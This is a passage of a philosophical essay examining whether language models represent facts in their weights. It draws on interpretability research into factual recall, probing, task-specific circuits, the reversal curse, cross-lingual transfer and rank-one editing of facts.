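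Rebuilding a fact is plausible when general knowledge can supply the missing details. It is much less plausible for arbitrary facts, such as the birthplaces of the invented people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. A model can't reliably name these birthplaces unless each one has affected its weights.

Even so, a difference in the weights need not have content. Markus Werning and Denis Perrin accept that each memory depends on its own trace but deny that the trace represents the past. This is close to the view that weights are only the categorical basis of a disposition. Langland-Hassan, in *Remembering, Imagining, and Memory Traces*, asks how tightly a trace constrains what a person recalls. He thinks the answer will decide whether remembering is a form of constructive imagining. The same question is useful for language models, and experiments can help measure how far the traces of a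 particular fact determine the model's answer.

### From "Colosseum" to "Italy"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence of steps by which two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". The account relies on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, each with its own weights.

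1. Enrichment: as the vector at the last token of the subject's name passes through the early layers, the MLP layers add information about many of the subject's attributes. At this point the model has not yet processed the words "is owned by".
2. Passing on the relation: attention brings information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, where the model must predict the next word.
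3. Extraction: in later layers, attention heads at the last position draw the requested attribute, "Apple", out of the enriched vector.

To find the order of these steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. They also converted the enriched vectors into words. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

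So the model gathers a good deal of information about the subject without needing a question first, and then selects from it rather than looking up a single fact. This selection resembles retrieval, but the model has to rebuild the vector it extracts the answer from every time it processes the name.

The selection is also less simple than these steps suggest. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found that several mechanisms each add to the scores of possible answers. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Some heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

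As a simplified example, suppose the heads that attend to the subject together add 2 to the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome", and those that attend to the relation together add 2 to the scores of both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets 4 and the others get 2, so the model answers correctly although neither group alone scored "Italy" above every alternative. The heads that attend to the subject can also raise the score of an irrelevant word. In a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raised the score of "basketball".

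*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that this kind of combination can be enough by itself to recall a fact. In its one-layer model, which has no MLP layer, one attention head adds up every attribute of the requested type and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject.

An answer produced by adding partial contributions is a reconstruction, but the contributions provide different evidence about storage. The heads that respond to "country" would favour Italy just as much if the question were about the Eiffel Tower. The information specific to the Colosseum comes through the subject. Someone who holds that weights encode knowledge can therefore accept that recall is additive and still look for a stored connection between the Colosseum and Italy.

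### More than one route to the same answer

More recent work makes that connection harder to locate. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to answer a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only some layers work on the vector for Merkel. In the layers between, they substituted the vectors the model had computed for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers' work on Merkel's name.

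They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models with about 8 billion parameters, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA 3.1 and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the initial embedding as a step. Many routes skipped layers. For about 80 per cent of the facts in each model, they also found an alternative route, usually through deeper layers.

For about a third of the facts, Hochman and colleagues could join the early steps of one route to the later steps of the other and still get the right answer. We would not expect this if the two routes were separate stored copies of the fact. It is unclear whether a model ever uses the alternative routes when nobody interferes with it.

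Models also differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. The claim that language models store facts in their MLP parameters may therefore be truer of some designs than others.

An MLP layer can be essential to recall without holding the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's learned embedding was roughly the sum of vectors for its attributes, and the MLP layer selected the attribute requested in the prompt. The researchers then froze the MLP layer and replaced the subjects' embeddings with ones that encoded a new set of random facts. Without retraining, the model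 answered many questions about the new facts correctly.

Destroying that MLP layer would have ruined the model's recall, although the facts were in the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this only in small models. In five large language models, they found that a simple calculation could often recover a subject's attributes from its vector. This usually worked best in the middle or later layers, after the model had added information to the vector, so the MLP layers may have supplied the attributes.

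### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

If recall is a process with several steps, it can fail even when the weights contain everything needed for the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Inside-Out* by comparing a model's answers with information in its activations. They asked each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to every question. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is right. None of the test questions appeared in the probe's training data.

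They measure knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. For example, they asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs. The model's own probabilities put "BMW" far ahead of everything else and ranked only three pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

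Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score based on output probabilities. The difference ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For about 7 per cent of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

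The probe has an advantage because its input includes the right answer. It only has to recognize the answer, like picking a name from a list, and for the Volvo bus the name itself may help. The result is strong evidence that the activations contain information that the model's answers don't reveal, but weaker evidence that the model holds the fact in a form it could use to produce the answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only the models' answers, which let them test larger models whose weights are not public. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, or that passage followed by a question. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction. For instance, a model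 might have to say where Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of those when they had to answer at once. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most popular pages and could directly recall 84.6 per cent of those it had encoded. For the least popular pages, the figures were 94.5 and 63.3 per cent. Most models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers.

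The ability to complete a passage may not be enough to call a fact "encoded". The median passage had 100 words, and a critic could say that it triggers a narrow disposition to continue familiar text. On that view, a model that completes the passage but fails a plain question about Oasis lacks a separate disposition to answer the question, not access to a stored fact. The list results are harder to explain this way, because a disposition to continue one passage would not by itself explain success in picking the right band from several.

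Letting a model generate intermediate text before it answers is a better test, because this changes the computation but not the weights. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason this way could use such text to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was at most 20 per cent. If the models had simply been inferring answers they had never stored, we would expect a smaller difference, though some inferences also depend on other encoded facts.

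Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why the intermediate text helps with questions that need no chain of reasoning. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's text with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Extra computation therefore helps even when the words have no useful content.

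The content of what the model writes before answering also helps it recall facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it had to answer immediately, but the right one when it first generated a list of kings. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the list with the statement of the answer removed, and the model was right again. Meaningless text of similar length did not have this effect.

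The list works like the extra detail "no wine" in the dinner network, which picks out one stored dinner where "Anna's house" alone produces a blend. It carries the same risk, because a false detail can lead to a wrong answer. When every fact in the intermediate text was true, the final answer was right in 41 per cent of cases on one set of questions and 71 per cent on the other. When at least one fact was false, those figures fell to 26 and 32 per cent. Harder questions account for part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

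Models may not make the best use of this process without help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that training with rewards for correct answers can teach a model to draw more knowledge from its own weights. A single failure to answer is therefore poor evidence that the weights lack a fact, just as a glass that doesn't break when dropped in packing material may still be fragile.

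### Decompression and confabulation

A network can still represent a fact that it has to rebuild at each recall. A compressed picture of a flag might be stored as an instruction to draw 60 white pixels and then 40 red ones in every row. The file contains no rows of pixels, so a program has to build the picture each time someone opens it, but we still say that the file stored the picture. An inactive pattern in a Hopfield network is likewise absent until the network rebuilds it.

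A network's memories share weights, but this makes no difference to whether a recalled fact is retrieved or rebuilt, since an archive can also compress a thousand pictures together using a shared list of common shapes.

Confabulation and decompression both build a detailed output from a cue and stored material, but they differ in where the details come from. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face might add eyelashes. They look right because the program has learned from many other faces, but it would have added the same ones whatever this person's eyelashes were like. With the decompressed flag, a different original would have produced a different file and therefore a different picture.

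Accuracy doesn't show whether a detail was retrieved, because a rebuilt detail, like the eyelashes, might happen to be right. A model asked for the birthplace of an obscure Norwegian painter might answer "Oslo" because many Norwegian painters come from there. If it would have given the same answer after training on texts that gave the painter's birthplace as Bergen, the answer came from the general pattern, even if the painter did come from Oslo. One answer can also mix the two, with a correct name from a specific trace and a plausible date from general patterns.

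Mistakes can help show where details come from. When Ravfogel and colleagues made their small models too narrow to store all the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, compared with less than 1 per cent expected by chance. This is like naming the euro when asked for France's capital. Such an answer still depends on something specific the model learned about France.

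Other errors depend much less on the subject. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that recall improves with a model's size and with how well the training data cover the topic. Small models asked about poorly covered topics fabricate references that follow a template. Similarly, when the network was given only "Anna's house", it produced a dinner from what the dinners there had in common, because the cue was not enough to pick one out.

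As the example of antibodies showed, something can have a specific origin without being a representation. A compressed file is different because a program uses it to build a picture of the original. Similarly, a language model's later layers use the enriched vector for "Colosseum" to supply a country or a city, so there is good reason to say that the vector represents facts about the Colosseum.

Whether the weights encode a fact depends on whether they are more like a compressed file or the program that opens it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small models, the embeddings act as the file and the MLP layer as the program, and we can replace one while keeping the other. In a large language model, the same MLP weights may serve as both, and nobody has yet separated the two roles in this way.

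## Must a stored fact be usable for many purposes to count as represented?

A phone book lists people by surname. Finding Anna Berg's number takes a few seconds, but finding whose number ends in 4417 could take days. Both searches lead to the same entry, which is far more useful for the first purpose than for the second.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that differences of this kind matter to whether information is explicit. On Steiner's account, Kirsh thought that explicitness depends less on where information is located than on how quickly a system can use it. Andy Clark built on this in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), which argues that we can't separate a code from the processes that read it. He proposed two scales, one for how easily a system can use a piece of information and another for how many ways it can use it. On this view, information spread across a network's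 weights could be explicit even if no distinct item carries it. Since "explicit" more often means that there is such an item, "usability" is a clearer name for the property that interested Kirsh and Clark.

Steiner objects that this is a theory of access to representations, not of what makes something a representation. One stage of the visual system might pass on a measurement that only the next stage can use. The measurement's use would be narrow, but it could still have a distinct vehicle and affect what the person sees. Similarly, a database entry that gives Paris as the capital of France would still have that content if only one program could read it.

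So a fact doesn't need many uses to count as represented. But variety of use can still be evidence of representation when nobody can find a distinct item that stores the fact, as with a network's weights. If one part of the weights helps a model with many tasks that involve France's capital but have little else in common, the natural explanation is that this part represents the fact that Paris is the capital.

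### Knowledge trapped in a procedure

Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in 1993 that a system can contain knowledge that is not yet available to it. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (Abrahamsen, 1993) describes one of their main examples. Children of three or four may have a reliable routine for drawing a person but be unable to change parts of it. Asked to draw a man who doesn't exist, an older child might leave off a leg, and later still might swap an arm with a leg. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argue that the child has redescribed the knowledge in the routine, turning it into data that other processes can use.

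They thought that simple neural networks were good models of the early stage, because a network's knowledge is part of the process that uses it. James McClelland had built a network model of how children learn to judge a balance scale. He recalls in *Taking Development Seriously* that Karmiloff-Smith thought it left out the more important part, redescription. One suggestion for adding redescription was to copy a trained network, strip the least relevant units from the copy, and keep both versions.

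Abrahamsen offers another explanation of the drawings. The older child may have had a concept of a leg all along and gained only a process for matching it to the right step of the drawing routine. A failure to use knowledge for a new task therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is stored badly, because the system may just be bad at the task.

We can test whether a language model uses one stored fact for many purposes. If the model stores a single content about France's capital, the same part of its weights should help it complete a sentence, answer a question, choose from a list and judge whether a statement is true. This requires more than a causal common factor behind the model's answers to different wordings of one question. We also have to check that the model can do each task at all.

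### Does a fact learned for one task appear in the others?

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, carried out a test of this kind. They used 230 facts from five relations, including countries' capitals and companies' headquarters, and six tasks:

- continuing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right answer from four
- choosing the wrong answer from two
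- judging a statement true or false

One study followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints saved during its training. A fact counted as retrieved on a task once the right answer's average probability, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. The model counted as competent at a task once it could retrieve at least a quarter of the facts on that task.

If all tasks draw on one store, a model should be able to use a fact in a new task as soon as it is competent at that task and can retrieve the fact in another. OLMo-3-7B became competent at four-way multiple choice after about 99,000 training steps. Suppose it could already fill in "Paris" as France's capital by step 80,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. If it can't, that is evidence against a shared store.

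The prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 fact-task pairs that could test it. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, the figure was 50.3 per cent. Facts carried over better from tasks that required the model to produce an answer than from tasks that only required it to choose one. This fits *The Future of Facts* (2026), which found that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families.

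The failure rate probably overestimates how often storage is separate. A model that has just reached the threshold for competence may still fail on three quarters of the facts, and some of those failures could reflect a half-learned task. A second analysis by Elhelo and colleagues partly addresses this problem. They tested whether they could predict the log probability of each right answer by adding a score for the fact to a score for the task, and they could not at any point in training. In the final model, 23 per cent of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and task. Even a shared store might produce some of this variation, though, because an easier task can't much increase the probability of an answer that is already nearly certain.

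### Switching off a fact for one task

Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that support one fact on one task, using four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact-task pair, they trained a mask, which is a list of MLP neurons and attention heads to switch off. The training rewarded masks that were small and met three conditions.

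- **Necessity:** switching off the chosen components reduces the right answer to chance level.
- **Sufficiency:** the chosen components can restore the answer when the prompt no longer names the subject. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with meaningless letters such as "xx" and gave those components the activations they had had for the original prompt.
- **Specificity:** neither intervention affects the same fact on other tasks, or other facts on the same task.

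They then tested the masks on wordings not used in training. A representative case involved facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B. There, switching off a fact's components for one task cut accuracy on that task by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent for the same fact on other tasks and for other facts on the same task. Restoring the original activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost by removing the country's name.

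The researchers had required the masks for different tasks to have no components in common. When they dropped this requirement, the masks for two tasks involving the same fact still shared only about 5 per cent of their combined neurons, compared with the 0.4 per cent expected by chance.

Elhelo and colleagues argue that there could not be one store that each task reads with separate machinery. If there were, damage to the store should affect a fact on every task, and damage to a task's machinery should affect every fact on that task, but the masks had neither effect.

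But suppose a library has one copy of each book and two card catalogues, one by title and one by author. If someone removes a book's card from the title catalogue, readers can't find that book by title, but they can still find it by author, and they can still find other books by title. The damage is specific to one book and one kind of search, although both catalogues lead to the same copy.

Elhelo and colleagues reply to a similar worry by arguing that any machinery specific to one fact encodes which fact it is used for, so their conclusion doesn't depend on where one draws the line between storing a fact and reading it. That may be enough for their purposes, but machinery could identify a fact without containing it, as a catalogue card identifies a book without containing its text. The sufficiency results have the same limitation, because the restored activations might only have carried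 information about which country the question concerned, and other weights might then have supplied the language.

The search was also unlikely to find a shared store, since it penalised any mask that disturbed the same fact on other tasks. The "entity cells" that seem to select a person or place might be one shared part. A more direct test would reverse the penalty and look for a small set of components whose removal destroys one fact on every task but leaves other facts intact.

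Elhelo and colleagues say they have not established how many sets of parameters encode each fact, and that parameters outside a mask may contribute too. All their facts are simple triples, and they trained masks only for facts that a model could already retrieve well on every task. The masks are good evidence that some components serve one fact in one task, but much weaker evidence that the tasks share no stored content.

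### What step-by-step reasoning recovers

Switching off the components for a task reduced the models' accuracy less when they could reason in writing before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 20 to 72 per cent when it had to answer at once and by 12 to 30 per cent when it could reason step by step.

Reasoning also made the model more vulnerable to damage to components used for other tasks. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for whichever other task did the most harm, immediate answers lost at most 8 per cent of their accuracy, while answers after reasoning lost 11 to 31 per cent. This is probably because reasoning draws on encodings tied to several tasks. For example, a model that can't pick Italy from a list may still be able to write "The Colosseum is in Italy" and then choose the matching option.

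When a model writes out a stored fact, the resulting sentence is an explicit representation that the model can use for almost anything. This is similar to the redescription that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith discuss, except that a child keeps the new representation, while the model's sentence affects only the text that follows and leaves the weights unchanged. By Kirsh's standard, a fact that the model has to write out first is less explicit than one it can use immediately, but it is still available.

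### Facts in reverse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model might learn that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, directed *A Journey through Time*, yet be unable to say who directed it. This seemed to be strong evidence that models learn one-way associations rather than facts.

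Later work has shown that the reversal curse depends heavily on training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes it to the order of words in the training text rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations, and reports that exposure to both orders largely removed it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from nearly zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data.

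A model that can answer in both directions might still have learned two separate associations. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, two such methods reached 86 and 45 per cent accuracy in reverse, compared with almost zero for ordinary training. But when the training never hid the celebrity's name, reverse accuracy fell to zero. The models apparently had to practise producing the name from the rest of the sentence.

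Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations in the MLP layers just before a model answered in each direction. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and they found no consistent linear step from one to the other. They take this to suggest two separate entries. But the model is about to name a film in one case and a person in the other, so we should expect different activations even if both answers depend on the same weights. The need for practice in each direction is better evidence of separate entries.

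Stronger models have less trouble with reversed questions about real facts. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded by the standard of Calderon and colleagues, it could directly recall 82.9 per cent when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. It therefore seems more likely that GPT-5 had trouble retrieving the reversed answers than that it lacked the information. But the training text may well contain a real fact in both orders, so GPT-5 could also have learned each order separately.

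### The same fact in two languages

Changing the language tests usability in a different way, since the task and the fact can stay the same while nearly all the words change. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small transformers, typically with about 2 million parameters, in two artificial languages on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. People and cities had the same names in both languages, so a model could not fail just because it didn't recognise a name.

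All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. When questioned in the other language, they were between 40 and 100 per cent accurate. The models that did well had developed similar activations for the same fact in both languages early in training, while the others had first grouped facts by language.

Blum and colleagues found that networks were more likely to keep facts separate by language when the language was easy to identify and when it helped to predict the answer, as when Spanish text makes a Spanish city more likely. Adding examples to even out the cities and dates across the two languages improved transfer, even when no additional facts appeared in both. The same kind of network can therefore share facts between languages or keep them apart, depending on its training data. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so whether facts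 are shared can also differ between kinds of fact within a single network.

Evidence from natural languages suggests that models often store the same fact separately for different languages. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier findings that this often happens even when a model gives the fact consistently in several languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English-trained model on Persian text. In their strictest condition, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact, and offered wrong answers close to the right one. A large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian.

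This condition makes it hard to tell why transfer failed. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script may not connect it with the English name. Someone who knows that Einstein died in Princeton would have the same trouble with an unfamiliar script, and we wouldn't conclude that they had stored the fact only for use in English. The experiments with artificial languages avoid this problem, but they use much smaller networks.

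### How much generality is it fair to ask for?

If a model has separate components for completing a sentence about France's capital and for picking the capital from a list, it resembles Evans's speaker with a separate state for each sentence. A critic could say that its weights hold a separate disposition for each combination of fact and task. Each disposition would still cover more than one wording, because the masks also worked on new wordings. Calderon and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of phrasing in any of the 13 models they tested.

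People's recall also depends on how someone asks. Elhelo and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s that found that access to a memory depends on how the conditions of learning relate to those of the test. Calderon and colleagues compare the facts that models recover by reasoning to words on the tip of the tongue. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, but we still say they know which letter comes before N. If knowledge required equally easy recall for every purpose, people would know much less than we ordinarily say they do.

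This comparison only partly helps the defender, because it shows that uneven recall is compatible with knowledge but not that it comes from a single stored content. People too may store some facts several times, or have some knowledge they can use only within a routine, as the young children in the drawing example seem to.

A fairer test would be whether a system, given enough time and a suitable prompt, can use a fact for a purpose it has never practised with that particular fact. A phone book and its reader can pass this test for a search by number. A model that can name Barrington's film but never its director, however much it reasons, fails. Failing would still not prove that the weights represent nothing, as the example of the database with only one reader shows. It would count more heavily against saying that the model *knows* the fact, because Cummins requires a system to be able to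 use what it knows as a premise in reasoning.

It is uncertain whether the strongest models store facts in this task-bound way. Finding masks requires access to a model's weights, and the largest model that Elhelo and colleagues masked has 27 billion parameters. Size made little difference within the range they studied. The 32-billion-parameter model failed the training prediction about as often as the smaller one, and the 27-billion-parameter model had similarly specific components.

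GPT-5's results on reversed questions show that a stronger model can use most of its facts more flexibly, especially when it reasons first. But if reasoning draws on several task-bound encodings, a model could become much more flexible while its weights still stored each fact in as many separate pieces as before.

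## What do editing and erasing facts show about how they are held?

Suppose a database has a single entry for France's capital. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in that entry changes every answer that relies on it, and deleting the entry removes the fact from the database. Researchers have tried to edit and erase facts in language models by changing their weights. If a model responded as the database does, it would be hard to deny that its weights had held the fact.

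### Finding a place to edit

The best-known way to change a single fact is rank-one model editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The paper also introduced causal tracing, a way to choose which weights to edit. Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and answers "Seattle". The researchers record its activations.
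2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings for the Space Needle's name, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector matters.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the MLP layers' contribution brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's contribution brought back 1.6.

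Restoring a vector might help only because it recovers the information that the prompt is about the Space Needle, which the noise had hidden. The fact itself could then be in the weights of later layers. Meng and colleagues investigated this by restoring a vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so the middle MLP layers evidently process the subject's name in a way the model needs to answer. Tracing measures activations, so they turned to editing to learn about the weights.

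### How a rank-one edit works

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, one editing method changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, which turns the hidden units' activations into the layer's output. The method treats this matrix as a linear associator whose keys are those activations.

1. It finds the key, k, by averaging the hidden units' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts that end with the name.
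2. It finds the new value, v, by searching for an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris". The search penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
3. It changes the matrix W so that it returns v for k:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the new value and what the matrix returns now. C, the covariance term, summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text by multiplying each key by itself to get a grid and combining the grids. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from common keys, so that the edit disturbs other outputs as little as possible. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single grid formed by multiplying two vectors.

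Without the covariance term, and with a key of length one, the formula is W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ. The matrix that stored the capitals of France and Japan has rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). France's key, (0.6, 0.8), returns (1, 1), the value for Paris. Suppose we want it to return (0, 2), the value for Lyon, instead. Subtracting (1, 1) from (0, 2) gives (−1, 1), and multiplying this by the key gives a grid with rows (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the grid to W gives W′, with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.4, 2.2).

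| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| France, (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Japan, (0.8, −0.6) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1.4, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) |

The edit changed all four weights, although only one country has a new capital. Japan's answer is the same because its key is at right angles to France's. The key (1, 0) overlaps with France's, so its output has shifted.

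The covariance term can prevent that shift, but it can also move the side effects to other keys. Suppose the layer's usual keys are France's and (1, 0), in equal numbers. C then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the full formula gives a matrix with rows (1.4, −1.05) and (−0.2, 2.65). France still gets Lyon, and (1, 0) returns exactly what it did before the edit. But Japan's key, which the sample left out, now returns (1.75, −1.75) instead of (1, −1). How precise an edit looks therefore depends partly on which inputs we test.

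The editing formula would work equally well on a matrix of random numbers, because it replaces whatever the matrix returns for the key. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but not that the layer supplied the old one.

Meng and colleagues' edits worked well by the standards of 2022. In tests on GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 99.9 per cent of facts, and for 99.1 per cent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer remained more probable in 78.9 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent before the edits. When the model was instead given ordinary further training on the new fact, that figure was 10.3 per cent. Some effects extended well beyond reworded prompts. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with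 inventing the first vaccine. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location to another city did not change the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needed a separate edit.

### Do edits work best where the fact is?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing a fact to particular layers barely helped predict how well edits to those layers would work. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, many of which tracing placed outside the layers that researchers normally edit. For each fact, they edited one layer at a time and compared the edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results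 raised this only to 94.8 per cent. In the layer that researchers usually edit, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing results there.

A ceiling effect is possible, because in every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the greatest possible rise in the new answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the findings were much the same when Hase and colleagues measured success on reworded prompts or by the effects on similar subjects. If an edit succeeds in almost any layer, its success in one layer is little reason to think that the fact was held there.

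They also tried erasing facts, since knowing where a fact is stored should make it easier to remove. Across several versions of the task and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the running total.

The same thing can happen in a conventional program. We could make a question-answering program print "Lyon" instead of "Paris" by changing either its database entry or the code that displays answers. Changing the display code works even though that code never stored the fact. So being able to edit a fact at a layer doesn't show that the layer stores it. Nor does it show that the fact has no particular location, since the database still holds "Paris" after we change the display code.

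The results therefore weaken one popular argument for stored facts, but they do not support the view that weights hold only dispositions. They also do not undermine Budding's point that an edited layer can be a common cause of the *new* answers.

### What else should change?

Someone who learned that France had moved its capital to Lyon would expect foreign embassies to move there too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* calls such changes ripple effects. The method that did best on its tests states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Models can evidently infer some consequences of a new fact stated in the prompt, so the failures of weight edits can't all be due to poor reasoning. An edited weight seems to supply the new answer without giving the model a premise it can reason from, so by Cummins's standard the model doesn't know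 the edited fact.

A database represents facts, but it would fail the same test. If it has one entry for France's capital and another for the city with the most embassies in France, changing the first does not change the second. A language model may likewise have learned both facts from its training text and stored them separately.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extended editing to models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. Answers of several tokens were particularly hard to edit. The ripple tests covered 100 edits to facts about popular subjects but scored only the successful edits, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. The scores for those edits were within or above the range for two conventional models. This is moderately encouraging, but a method that succeeds only with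 the easiest edits may look better on ripple effects than one that succeeds with nearly every edit.

### Is an edit a change of belief?

It isn't always clear which of a model's other answers should change when one fact is edited. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares editing with the philosophical problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should respond to new information. If you learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, you could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. The rational conclusion depends on what else you believe and on who told you. An edit usually supplies only a prompt and a new answer, with no source or evidence.

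A language model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many writers and may imitate different ones in different contexts. If an edit works in some contexts and fails in others, it may have changed what the model says only when it imitates some of those writers. Alternatively, the model may be more like a database, in which case its developers are responsible for keeping the entries consistent. Training that rewards truthful answers pushes a model towards having views of its own, but nobody knows how far.

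Even a model with its own beliefs might have no way to revise them when someone edits it. Hase and colleagues point out that models learn from a fixed body of text, which gives them no obvious practice in updating their beliefs as the world changes. An edit made with a few more steps of similar training may not engage whatever ability they have to revise them. There is some evidence that models learn more from sources that have proved informative, so they may have some of this ability.

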